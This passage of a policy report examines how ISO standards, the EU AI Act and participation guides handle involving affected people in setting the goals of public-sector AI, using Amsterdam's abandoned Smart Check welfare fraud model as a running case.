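6. The design team combines skills and perspectives from several disciplines.

The standard deals with affected non-users mainly under its first principle, clause 5.2, which recommends that designers identify all relevant groups and consider everyone the system can affect, directly or indirectly. Clause 5.3, on involvement, covers only users. ISO's definition of users includes people who support a system, for example by maintaining it or training others, but in Amsterdam the users were mainly the caseworkers. The standard therefore recommended identifying and considering the applicants, but not involving them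 throughout the project.

Even for users, the active involvement that ISO recommends in clause 5.3 can mean helping with the design, supplying data or judging proposed solutions. Caseworkers might help to design a tool, let a researcher watch them process applications, or try out a prototype and report what confuses them. A team could follow the clause even if it chose the purpose and the prediction target itself, trained the model, and invited caseworkers only to test the screens. Taking part in design would give caseworkers more influence, but clause 5.3 would still not entitle them to decide anything.

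The clause gives some guidance on making user involvement more than a token session. The people involved should have abilities, characteristics and experience that reflect the range of intended users. When an organisation orders a custom-made system, the people who will work with it can deal directly with the developers. The users of consumer products are scattered, so "appropriate representatives" may stand in for them. ISO also states that involvement becomes more effective as developers and users interact more. The research is less definite, and He and Sheu found no benefit from involvement in itself.

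ISO gives several reasons for involving users. They know their tasks, they can predict how people are likely to work with a new system, and taking part can make them more willing to accept it. Workers who helped choose a system's purpose may accept it because it serves them, but a manager can also use a workshop to win acceptance for a purpose that has already been settled.

ISO defines usability as the extent to which "specified users" can achieve "specified goals" in a given setting with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, but the definition does not settle who specifies the goals. A fraud model could be highly usable because it lets caseworkers quickly and accurately pick applications for investigation with little frustration, even if the city would have done better to look for people who had never claimed what they were owed.

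Clause 7.3 covers identifying the needs of users and other stakeholders (7.3.2), deriving user requirements (7.3.3) and resolving trade-offs between user requirements (7.3.4). Of these three headings, only the first includes other stakeholders. Some caseworkers may want a full explanation of each score while others want a screen they can read in ten seconds, which is a trade-off between user requirements. But if caseworkers want more warnings and applicants want no scores at all, they disagree about the system's purpose, and a team should not treat that as a detail of the interface.

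The stress on early needs in 15288 is compatible with the principle of iteration in 9241-210, though the two may seem to conflict. ISO explains that nobody can specify every detail of human-computer interaction at the start, and that many needs emerge only as people respond to possible solutions. This is a good reason to keep asking people what they need, but it concerns the design of the interaction and doesn't justify putting off discussion of the system's purpose.

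9241-210 is more concrete than 15288 about the evidence an assessor can use. ISO lists typical outputs: a description of the users and their setting, a description of their needs, a specification of requirements, and the results of evaluations. Annex B provides a checklist to support claims of conformance. A team can use these documents to show that it studied its users and tested its designs with them. To find out whether anyone outside the team influenced the objective, an assessor would have to compare the purpose and measures of success before and after users saw them.

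### The newer standards for AI

ISO and its partners have since published standards that deal with AI or with ethical values. ISO/IEC (2023) based its standard for the life cycle of AI systems, 5338, on 15288 and its software counterpart, and added processes specific to AI. It covers both machine learning and heuristic systems, which work by rules of thumb. The first technical process is still business or mission analysis, followed by the definition of stakeholder needs. An AI project that adopts 5338 therefore has the same opportunity to discuss its purpose before it collects data, and the same reason to check who took part in that discussion.

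ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) describe ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which is also IEEE's standard 7000, as a set of processes by which "engineers and technologists" can take ethical values into account while they explore a concept and develop it. This is a good stage at which to discuss objectives, but the description assigns the work to engineers, much as value-sensitive design leaves it to designers. According to the same description, the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A team that agrees on fairness as a value still has to choose what its model predicts and which errors matter most.

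ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) has the clearest requirements. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI through policies, objectives and regular checks. It defines an "interested party" as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected. Clause 4.2 requires the organisation to determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address.

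Suppose a city identifies welfare applicants as an interested party, records that they do not want an algorithm to score them, and records that it will not address this requirement. The city appears to have done what clause 4.2 requires. The exercise still has some value, because the city has had to notice the applicants and make a choice it can later be asked to explain. But the choice remains the city's. Under a note to the definition of "objective", the organisation likewise sets its own AI objectives, in line with its own AI policy.

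Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to have a process for assessing an AI system's potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The assessment has to cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The clause doesn't require organisations to consult the people affected. An employee could carry out a conscientious assessment without speaking to any of them, and miss, for example, that patients without transport have illnesses that were never recorded. The standard's introduction lists "involvement of interested parties" among crucial management processes, but the introduction doesn't set requirements.

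Outside firms certify organisations against 42001, so buyers are likely to see it in suppliers' claims. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved it without changes as a European standard. ISO/IEC record in that edition that national standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. This requirement does not oblige companies to follow 42001, and the standard's European status does not by itself count as proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under Article 40 of the act, a standard creates a presumption of compliance only if the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements it covers.

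ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out the impact assessments that 42001 requires. ISO/IEC (2025) published it in May 2025 as guidance, so following it is voluntary. The final draft, circulated in January 2025, advises an organisation to decide when in a system's life it will make an assessment and to document its process. The organisation may limit full assessments to high-risk systems if it defines "high-risk". The draft also advises reassessing a system before changing its intended use, data or type. This advice would have been useful to CarCorp, which changed its prediction target without debating who would be worse off.

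The draft also lists people who can contribute to an assessment: staff in research, marketing, security and legal departments, labour representatives, and "other relevant interested parties". Affected people who do not use the system fit only in the last category. The published version has a separate clause on documenting directly affected parties, which makes them harder to overlook. The introduction mentions assuring affected parties that the organisation has appropriately considered a system's impacts, but it can do this without involving them.

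An assessment under 42005 also documents the system's purpose. If a team first documents the purpose when the model is nearly finished, it will describe an objective that others have already chosen. The organisation chooses when to assess, so it could instead start by assessing a two-page proposal, with affected people present and having no system as one of the options. The guidance permits this but does not require it.

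| Document | Stage | Who is involved | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2023 | Whole life of a system, with purpose and needs first | Stakeholders, including people the system influences | Voluntary; full or tailored conformance |
| ISO 9241-210:2019 | Throughout design and development | Users take part; designers take account of others | Voluntary; the six principles are recommendations |
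| ISO/IEC 5338:2023 | Whole life of an AI system, with purpose and needs first | Stakeholders, when the team defines needs | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022 | Concept and early development | Engineers and technologists consider ethical values | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Continuing management of AI | The organisation identifies interested parties and decides which of their requirements to address | Voluntary, but contains requirements for those who claim conformity |
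| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Whenever the organisation chooses to assess impacts | Staff, labour representatives and other interested parties can contribute | Voluntary guidance |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is law, unlike an ISO standard. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system (or have one developed) and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one in their work. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A model like Smart Check would probably be high-risk, and a city that built one for itself would be both provider and deployer.

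Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems.

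Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people affected. Under recital 96, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, particularly in the public sector. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no obligation of its own. The final act left out a stronger provision in the European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023, which would have required deployers other than small and medium-sized companies to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond.

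The timing also limits the assessment. A deployer has to complete it before using the system, but by then the provider has normally fixed the intended purpose, chosen the target and trained the model. A hospital that bought the cost-predicting health software could identify a risk to Black patients and add safeguards or refuse to use the product, but it could not easily change the target. An organisation that develops its own system, as Amsterdam did, can start the assessment while the objective is still a proposal.

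Before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace, Article 26(7) requires it to inform the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to the system. The act does not require the employer to negotiate, although national law on works councils may. An employer could satisfy Article 26(7) with a clear notice about a system it had already bought. The Norwegian agreement of 1975 went further by giving employees' representatives time to respond before a decision took effect. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them, which would cover many welfare applicants.

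The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, it made these duties, set out in Articles 26 and 27, apply to the high-risk uses described here from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules for these uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, the proposed limit was 2 August 2028. The date that binds a deployer depends on what Parliament and the member states decided about that proposal, so an assessor should check Article 113 in the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version. A public body now planning a system has reason to prepare the assessment whichever date applies, because a system that takes two years to develop could come into use after the later date.

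Article 95 comes closest to joint objective-setting. It asks the EU's AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover any AI system, whether high-risk or not. A code may include "the promotion of stakeholders' participation" in the design of AI systems, alongside diverse development teams. Recital 165 names trade unions and consumer organisations among the possible participants. Providers and deployers can write the codes themselves or with civil society groups, and the codes should have clear objectives and indicators for measuring whether signatories achieve them. A city could, for example, commit to discussing every proposed welfare algorithm with applicants before it approves a budget, and to publishing how many proposals it changed or dropped afterwards.

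## Choosing who takes part and what they can decide

A city that promised to discuss every welfare algorithm with applicants would still have to choose which applicants to invite and tell them how much they could change. Three sets of guidance cover how to involve people in AI projects. The *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, is for anyone who designs AI products in business, government or the voluntary sector. ECNL tested it with the chat platform Discord and with the city of Amsterdam. The *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence*, from the GovAI Coalition, a group of government agencies, includes letters and forms that officials can adapt. *Stakeholder Engagement for Responsible AI* introduces draft guidelines from the non-profit Partnership on AI for people who develop AI systems.

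### Mapping the people affected

Organisers start by listing everyone the system could affect. The GovAI Coalition calls users direct stakeholders and affected non-users indirect stakeholders. For a system on a city bus, the drivers and passengers are direct stakeholders, and nearby cyclists and pedestrians are indirect ones. The coalition also lists "influencers", people whom stakeholders trust, such as faith and union leaders. They can help organisers reach people, but the system may not affect them.

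ECNL and SocietyInside offer six questions for finding stakeholders, which they adapted from the Consultation Institute. Applied to Smart Check, the questions might have produced this list:

| Question | People it might have found in Amsterdam |
|---|---|
| Who is directly affected? | Welfare applicants |
| Who is indirectly affected? | Partners and children who live on the same benefit |
| Who could be affected in particular circumstances? | People with several past addresses, which the model took into account |
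| Whose help does the system need? | Caseworkers and fraud investigators |
| Who has expertise? | Welfare lawyers and researchers who study algorithmic bias |
| Who has relevant experience? | People the city had investigated without cause, and the advocates who helped them |

The questions about help and expertise mostly identify professionals, who are easy to find and can usually attend during working hours. If the organiser invites people in the order they reply, professionals will probably take most of the places.

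The next step is to find people missing from the list. The GovAI Coalition suggests asking who was affected by earlier projects but overlooked, and which groups are not regularly involved in the agency's technology decisions. It also advises officials to look up known weaknesses of the technique they plan to use. Computer vision, for example, has been less accurate for Black people and worse at detecting people in wheelchairs, so a city that wants to count pedestrians with cameras should invite both groups. Officials can check for such weaknesses only after someone has proposed a technique, so this check cannot help with the earlier question of whether to use AI.

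Lists also tend to omit the people whose data trains the model. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers who influence AI systems but have only an indirect relationship with them. They call one type the "reluctant data contributor", whose data goes into a system without real consent. Smart Check was trained on the city's past investigations. The people investigated might never apply for welfare again, but they knew whether the city's findings about them were right.

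Organisers can then rank the groups. ECNL and SocietyInside plot them on a grid by how strongly the system affects them and how much influence they have over it. They advise starting with the people most affected and working outwards. Their examples of people who are strongly affected but have little influence include migrants undergoing risk assessment at a border and residents of heavily policed, poorer neighbourhoods. Without such a grid, organisers may be tempted to start with whoever could block the project.

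In another example, they mistakenly put groups with little knowledge of AI, such as elderly people, in the corner for low impact and low influence. A pensioner who has never heard of machine learning may still depend on a payment that an algorithm checks. It is safer to rank groups separately for each system, by how badly an error could hurt them, how easily they could get it corrected, and whether they can avoid the system. The GovAI Coalition asks officials to choose at least three groups to prioritise.

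### Individuals, organisations or a random sample

The GovAI Coalition recruits mainly through community organisations. Its ideal partner has a direct relationship with the people it serves, full-time staff, and some policy or advocacy work. The agency asks the partner for two hours of a staff member's time to help set up one or more 90-minute conversations, each with up to eight members and staff. Partnership on AI also directs developers towards organisations that represent marginalised communities. People may speak more freely beside someone they already trust, and an organisation can still press for an answer a year later, as the Norwegian unions could. But recruiting through organisations misses people who don't belong to one, and small volunteer groups may lack the staff to take part.

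ECNL and SocietyInside accept a wider range of participants, including people with direct experience. They also accept "proxies", such as researchers, relatives and carers, who can describe what a group goes through without belonging to it. They recommend involving the general public when a technology affects a large share of citizens or challenges fundamental rights, or when a policy needs citizens' consent.

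A random sample of the public suits broad questions, such as whether a city should use algorithms to investigate its residents at all, but it is a poor way to hear from a small group. Around 35,000 of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents received welfare at the end of 2024, so a random panel of 100 residents would include about four recipients. An organiser who wants applicants' views can draw names at random from recent applicants. This reaches people who don't belong to any organisation and makes it harder to pick only agreeable participants. For a system like Smart Check, a panel chosen this way could work alongside a claimants' organisation that stays involved after the panel has finished.

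### Pay, access and protection from reprisal

The GovAI Coalition's model invitation offers each participant a $100 gift card per session and the partner organisation $300. Ajmani and colleagues paid $25 for interviews of about an hour. ECNL and SocietyInside recommend paying for people's time, travel and childcare, and paying civil society groups as well as individuals, but they don't suggest amounts. Before offering money to welfare recipients, an organiser should find out whether a gift card or other payment counts as income, which could reduce their benefits.

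At the coalition's rates, two sessions with each of three groups of eight would cost $4,800 in gift cards, plus $900 if each partner received one payment. Interpreters, childcare and staff time would cost extra. Amsterdam told reporters published by the Pulitzer Center that it had spent an estimated €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Some people will need more than money to take part. The coalition recommends familiar places, convenient times, interpreters and accessible buildings. In 2024, Portland, Oregon, held two introductory sessions on AI, one in English and one in Spanish, before a public conversation about the city's use of it. When ECNL tested its framework on Amsterdam's "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces, some residents said they preferred WhatsApp and email to the city's usual channels.

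Participants may also fear reprisals, especially if they depend on the organisation consulting them. A welfare recipient who criticises the welfare office may worry that it will look more closely at their file. Under the GovAI Coalition's consent form, participants can skip questions, leave early with full pay, and later ask the agency not to use what they said. The agency promises them anonymity but may name their organisation. When only eight people from a small group attend, colleagues may easily guess who said what. ECNL and SocietyInside suggest using independent facilitators whom participants trust, and warn that in some countries merely attending a meeting about human rights can be dangerous. A welfare office could also promise in writing that its caseworkers and investigators will never see the names or recordings, and have an outside body keep them.

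### Terms to settle before the first session

People need to know what they can change before they agree to take part. Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as three steps, each depending on the one before. People are informed, they consent, and they have agency, meaning they can shape the outcome and their own part in it. If a welfare applicant agrees to help design a welfare system, then learns at the first meeting that participants can change only the wording of its letters, the applicant has not given informed consent.

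The written terms should therefore list the decisions that are open and name who makes each one. The GovAI Coalition provides a matrix for this, with rows that range from informing the public to letting the public make the final decision. Its columns show who does the work, who is accountable, whom the agency consults and whom it merely informs. Only one person or body can be accountable for each task, which makes it harder for officials to pass an unwelcome recommendation back and forth. Even in the row where the public decides, the coalition's completed example makes senior leaders or the city council accountable, because they have to approve giving the public that power. Participants should ask whether those leaders or the council could later take it back.

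The terms must also state whether "do not build" is a possible outcome. ECNL and SocietyInside want developers to examine whether a system is needed before they design it. They warn that consultation may show the basic idea to be harmful, so senior staff should be involved early enough to accept a change of direction. In the GovAI Coalition's outreach plan, consultation starts later, after an agency has proposed a particular technology, though the agency still asks for views on "whether and how" to use it. The plan's sample session gives 15 minutes each to hopes, concerns and expectations but none to whether to go ahead, so an official who follows the template should add time for that.

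A city can change an AI project's objective without stopping the project. San José, California, planned to test AI that would detect problems on its streets, including graffiti and homeless encampments. After surveys and meetings with residents, including an advisory board of people with lived experience, the city dropped graffiti and encampments because of privacy concerns and started with potholes and rubbish. The coalition reports that residents' priorities moved the project towards road safety and away from surveillance and enforcement.

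The last term is how organisers reply to participants' suggestions. ECNL and SocietyInside expect developers to record which suggestions they reject, explain why, and ask participants what they think of the explanation before the system goes into use. They set no deadline. The GovAI Coalition asks agencies to report what they heard within a month, then use it in their decisions and announce next steps about a month later, but it puts less emphasis on explaining rejections. An organiser could combine the two approaches by promising a written answer to every recommendation within a month, signed by the person who made the decision. Partnership on AI's announcement does not cover payment, decision power or replies.

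Had Amsterdam written terms for Smart Check in 2019, they might have looked like this:

| Decision | Applicants' part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to score applicants | Recommend for or against, after comparing other ways to reduce errors | The elected city council, with written reasons if it rejects the advice |
| What the system is for | Draft its purpose with caseworkers | The alderman for social affairs |
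| Which personal data it uses | Object to any item | The alderman, with written reasons for keeping an item |
| Which errors count most | Settle the order of importance after hearing from caseworkers | The applicants' panel |
| The score that triggers an investigation | Give advice after seeing test results | The alderman |

### What happened with Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care over Smart Check than many governments take over such systems. The Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly through an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they examined. The city hoped the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam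 Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, which represented the people the model would score, did not approve it.

The council had three main objections, according to openresearch.amsterdam. It thought that treating age and some other characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The city removed the variables it thought could be discriminatory and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. These changes answered the first objection and part of the second, but not the third. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to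 begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" and had no vote on it.

Meanwhile the city had tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether it was fair depended on the measure. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants would have faced needless investigation more often. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.60% of the Dutch and only 33.33% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the first measure because needless investigations do harm. This was reasonable, but it was a judgement about people's lives, and applicants were at least as well placed to make it as data scientists.

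To reduce the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases that had deserved investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

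The model then screened nearly 1,600 real applications during the pilot. Its bias had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged too many people overall. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low, since over half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer people, but the new bias was harder to explain.

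The project team wanted about another year to refine the model. Hans de Zwart, the adviser who had questioned its purpose, recommended in early November 2023 that the city abandon it, and the alderman stopped it later that month. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The Participation Council had asked De Koning and his colleagues to stop before they tried the model on real applications, and by then its warning about discrimination had proved well founded. They could reply that they had tested the system, found it inadequate and ended it before it harmed many people.

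Stopping left an unfair process in place. The city's analysis had shown that its caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to that process "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always maintained that the old process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. If "do not build" is an option, participants should therefore also be able to discuss what happens instead, including changes to the existing process.

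### How Amsterdam changed its rules

In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The municipality explained in its published decision that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check.

A year later the city created a successor, the Advisory Council, with up to 12 members. Its rules, set out in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), are clearer than those most participants get. The city's executive must give the council timely information and explicitly take account of advice that arrives on time. City staff explain policy questions and write up the advice as members wish. Members can also advise on plans and projects without being asked, so they could comment on an algorithm while it is still a proposal, if they knew about it.

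Other rules favour the city. The council has six weeks to answer a request and can extend this once, by up to four weeks. After that, the executive may ignore its advice. The ordinance does not require the executive to explain a refusal. The executive also appoints the members and the chair, and pays members only a capped expense allowance. An amendment, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), guarantees clients and their organisations at least six of the 12 seats.

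### When representatives do not speak for their group

De Koning blamed the Participation Council's opposition partly on emotion about the benefits system. Van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the late 1970s, said everyone on the council opposed the algorithm. But the views of 15 council members cannot show how opinion was divided among 35,000 recipients, some of whom may have preferred an algorithm to a suspicious caseworker. A confidential survey of randomly chosen recipients that described both options fairly could have tested whether most agreed with the council. Even if most did not, the council's argument about fundamental rights would still have needed an answer, because its merit does not depend on how many people share it.

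The problem is worse when the representatives are professionals. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families after someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county described community engagement as a priority throughout the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), an analysis of participation in public-sector AI, found that professionals took part in place of the affected families, and that objections to the tool's premise were no longer under consideration by the time participation began. Social workers may know a lot about families under investigation, but they may also have their own interest in how the county investigates them.

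Some people, such as young children, need others to speak for them. The organiser can ask each representative how they know what the group thinks, when they last asked, and who in the group disagrees. Amsterdam's ordinance requires the Advisory Council to involve welfare recipients and organisations outside its membership. An organiser can also meet some members of the group without their representatives, and record which evidence came from a representative, so that no one later mistakes a social worker's evidence for a parent's.

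### Asking the same people again and again

Organisers who want to involve marginalised people tend to contact the same few organisations. In one year, the transport department, the housing office and the police may each approach a refugee charity about a separate AI project, and each give it an introduction to machine learning. The GovAI Coalition advises officials to ask colleagues about existing contacts, and to find out who took part in earlier projects and how those relationships developed. Officials may be able to answer some questions from the notes of earlier sessions, without another meeting. Departments can also share a session, or pay a charity for a set number of days a year and let its staff choose which projects to spend them on.

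A standing panel reduces the need to recruit and gives members time to learn the subject, but it puts the work on a few people, who may grow close to the officials they advise. Amsterdam limits Advisory Council members to two three-year terms so that others get a chance to serve. It also bars former members of the old Participation Council, which spares long-serving members further work but excludes people who remember Smart Check. A city could keep that knowledge by paying former members to brief new ones.

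Taking part is a greater burden for people whose advice is ignored. The Participation Council stopped engaging with Smart Check after about six months, when further meetings had failed to settle its main objection. An agency should answer a group's last recommendations before asking for more.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Some developers may want to avoid these difficulties by simulating participants. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can answer questions as a single mother applying for welfare in Amsterdam. The developer can vary her age, nationality and housing, and collect a thousand answers in an afternoon.

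There is a reasonable case for using simulated applicants as preparation. They can reveal that a briefing is confusing or a survey question is leading. Their responses may also include objections the team had not considered or groups missing from its map. This doesn't require real people to give up an evening or risk annoying the office that pays their rent. Organisations that already have too many requests also benefit from a better first draft.

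The case against replacing participants with them is much stronger. A model can draw only on what people have written down or what its users tell it. The most useful thing a participant knows may be something nobody has recorded, such as why a patient missed treatment or an investigator's mistake in a case file. The developer also writes the role, so if a team has a mistaken picture of its applicants, the model's answers will be fluent but reflect that mistake. A model answering as "a welfare recipient" may also hide disagreements among recipients. Developers can find out how accurate the answers are only by asking real people, and a model that matches those people's views on familiar questions could still get their views on a new system wrong.

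If people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, even a perfectly accurate simulation of their answers would not satisfy it. In Ajmani and colleagues' terms, the real applicants are not informed, do not consent and gain no agency when a program answers for them. They cannot refuse to take part, withdraw an answer or complain when the developer breaks a promise. A simulated Participation Council could not have walked out, even if it had predicted every one of the real council's objections.

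The guidance says little about simulating participants. ECNL and SocietyInside mention generating synthetic data points for under-represented groups, but to balance a dataset rather than to choose participants, and they tell developers to acknowledge the limits of such data. A sensible rule is to use simulations only before sessions with real people, tell those people about it, and leave simulated answers out of any count of who took part. Paying eight real applicants for a session costs $800 at the GovAI Coalition's rate, so expense is seldom a good reason to leave them out.

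## Running the sessions in which objectives are worked out

By the time participants meet, they should know which decisions are open to them. The sessions then have to move from discussing what is wrong at present to deciding what, if anything, to build. Published guides each cover part of this process, and the table combines those parts into one sequence, using the example of a city considering a system like Smart Check. The times are estimates for a system that could seriously harm people.

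| Step | Materials | Time | Output | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Study present practice | Interviews, a day beside caseworkers, ten closed files | Two to four weeks of the team's time | A flowchart of how people really do the work | Only managers have described the work |
| 2. Agree the problem | The flowchart, a draft problem statement, blank cards | 90 minutes | A two-sentence statement, with any dissent | The statement already mentions a model or a score |
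| 3. Consider remedies without AI | Blank cards, someone who can estimate costs | 90 minutes | A costed shortlist that includes changing nothing | Only the AI proposal has a budget |
| 4. Explain the proposed AI | Invented applications to sort by hand, a glossary, accounts of similar systems that failed | 90 minutes | Each participant's own account of what the system would do with an application | People can define machine learning but can't say how it would affect them |
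| 5. Sketch possible roles | Paper screens, craft materials, a list of roles | 90 minutes | Two or three sketches of who does what | Every sketch resembles the facilitator's example |
| 6. List harms and limits | The sketches, unfinished stories, a risk sheet | 90 minutes | Harms, who would suffer them, and uses to rule out | The list covers only risks to the city |
| 7. Decide | A draft report, the shortlist of remedies | 90 minutes, then up to a month for the reply | A recommendation to proceed, change or stop, with reasons and counter-arguments | Nobody has discussed stopping |

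The six meetings take nine hours of each participant's time. For a tool that can do less harm, a team could agree on the problem and discuss remedies in one meeting, then cover the rest in a second. It should still discuss remedies that don't use AI. None of the three recent projects described below seems to have discussed such remedies, and all three had settled on AI before the participants arrived.

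### Present practice and the problem

The people who commission a system often know the official procedure better than the real one, so the team starts by watching the work and interviewing both the people who do it and the people it affects. *AMINA* (2026) describes the design of an AI assistant for non-profits that help immigrants. The researchers held interviews first, then used a co-design session to turn the difficulties they had found into features. In a welfare office, the team could sit with caseworkers for a day, follow ten closed files from application to decision, and draw a flowchart of the steps. Caseworkers and applicants should correct the flowchart separately, since a caseworker may not want to describe a shortcut in front of the people it affects.

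A European project called HumAIne used flowcharts in this way. It is developing AI to support decisions in manufacturing, health care, finance, energy and city services. *Co-creation Design Patterns for Human-AI Teaming* (Emmanouilidis, Zotelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first phase, from April to June 2024. Technology developers and representatives of the organisations that would try the systems first met in person in workshops averaging 20 people. They then added to online whiteboards in their own time, and finished with online workshops averaging 16 people.

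For each planned system, the participants worked through nine topics: its context and aims, its types of user, what those users want to do, the components it needs, how people and AI will share the work, the current and future workflows, the decisions involved, the criteria for success, and the risks. In the manufacturing case, the partners could draw the existing process at the start but had no shared picture of the future one. Over the three months, they developed that picture, a map of the key decisions, and a preliminary set of targets and success criteria. They eventually split the future process into two charts, one for development and one for daily operation, because whoever ran the system might have business concerns that the developers did not have.

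Thirteen participants rated the online part, giving the live workshop 4.42 out of 5 for engagement and the work in their own time 3.88. One wrote that people had not understood some of the technologies well enough to concentrate on what users needed. Another wanted an explanation of the symbols in the diagrams, and if project partners needed one, welfare applicants will too. The partners liked the process, but their ratings don't measure whether it produced better targets. Emmanouilidis and colleagues do not report how many participants worked on a shop floor, and everyone had joined a project whose purpose was to deliver AI.

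The flowchart helps the group agree on what the problem is. A good problem statement describes what goes wrong and for whom, and leaves the remedy open. For example, "The city cannot tell which applications to investigate" leads straight to a scoring model, while "Applicants make mistakes that later leave them in debt" could also lead to a clearer application form.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, call this stage "co-framing". They want it to produce a shared definition of the problem, a first list of risks and a plan for further participation. One of their guiding questions is how citizens' views will reshape the initial problem statement. An organiser can answer this by keeping the first draft of the statement and comparing it with the final one. The proposal is untested. It came from workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and advocates, which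 included no lay citizens.

### Remedies without AI

Participants first write down, individually, anything that might reduce the problem. In a welfare office, they might suggest rewriting a confusing question, phoning applicants before opening an investigation, or writing off small overpayments. Someone who knows the budget then estimates each idea's cost and likely effect. The AI proposal will usually come with a business case, so the other ideas need comparable preparation. Otherwise, the group will probably choose the AI proposal because it is more developed.

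*AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes work with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, which respond to harm by repairing it and changing the conditions behind it. The researchers began by asking what people would want technology for at all, then drew up an evaluation scheme from the practitioners' values. They plan to test language models in order of complexity and choose the simplest one that does what the community wants. A city could follow the same rule but first consider whether it could meet the community's needs without a model.

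In the sequence in the table, participants discuss other remedies before they learn about AI, because a group that has just spent 90 minutes learning about AI is likely to look for ways to use it. People cannot compare options they don't understand, so participants wait until the final meeting, when they know what the AI proposal could do, to compare it with the other remedies.

### Explaining AI to participants

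Participants need to know what information goes into the proposed system, what comes out, what someone will do with the result, and how often and for whom it is likely to be wrong. It also helps to discuss the limits of this system and its data, because general statements about what AI cannot do go out of date within months.

A facilitator can explain a scoring model by having participants do the scoring themselves. The facilitator hands out 20 invented applications and a simple rule, such as adding a point for each recent change of address, and the group flags the five with the most points. The facilitator then reveals which applications contained errors, so participants can see who was wrongly flagged. Someone will usually ask why moving house should count against anybody.

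Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, point to comicboarding, in which people discuss and complete partly drawn comic strips about a system. In the studies they cite, this and similar methods helped participants give detailed criticism, including about whether the problem as the developers had framed it mattered to their community. Saxena and colleagues also warn that there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI.

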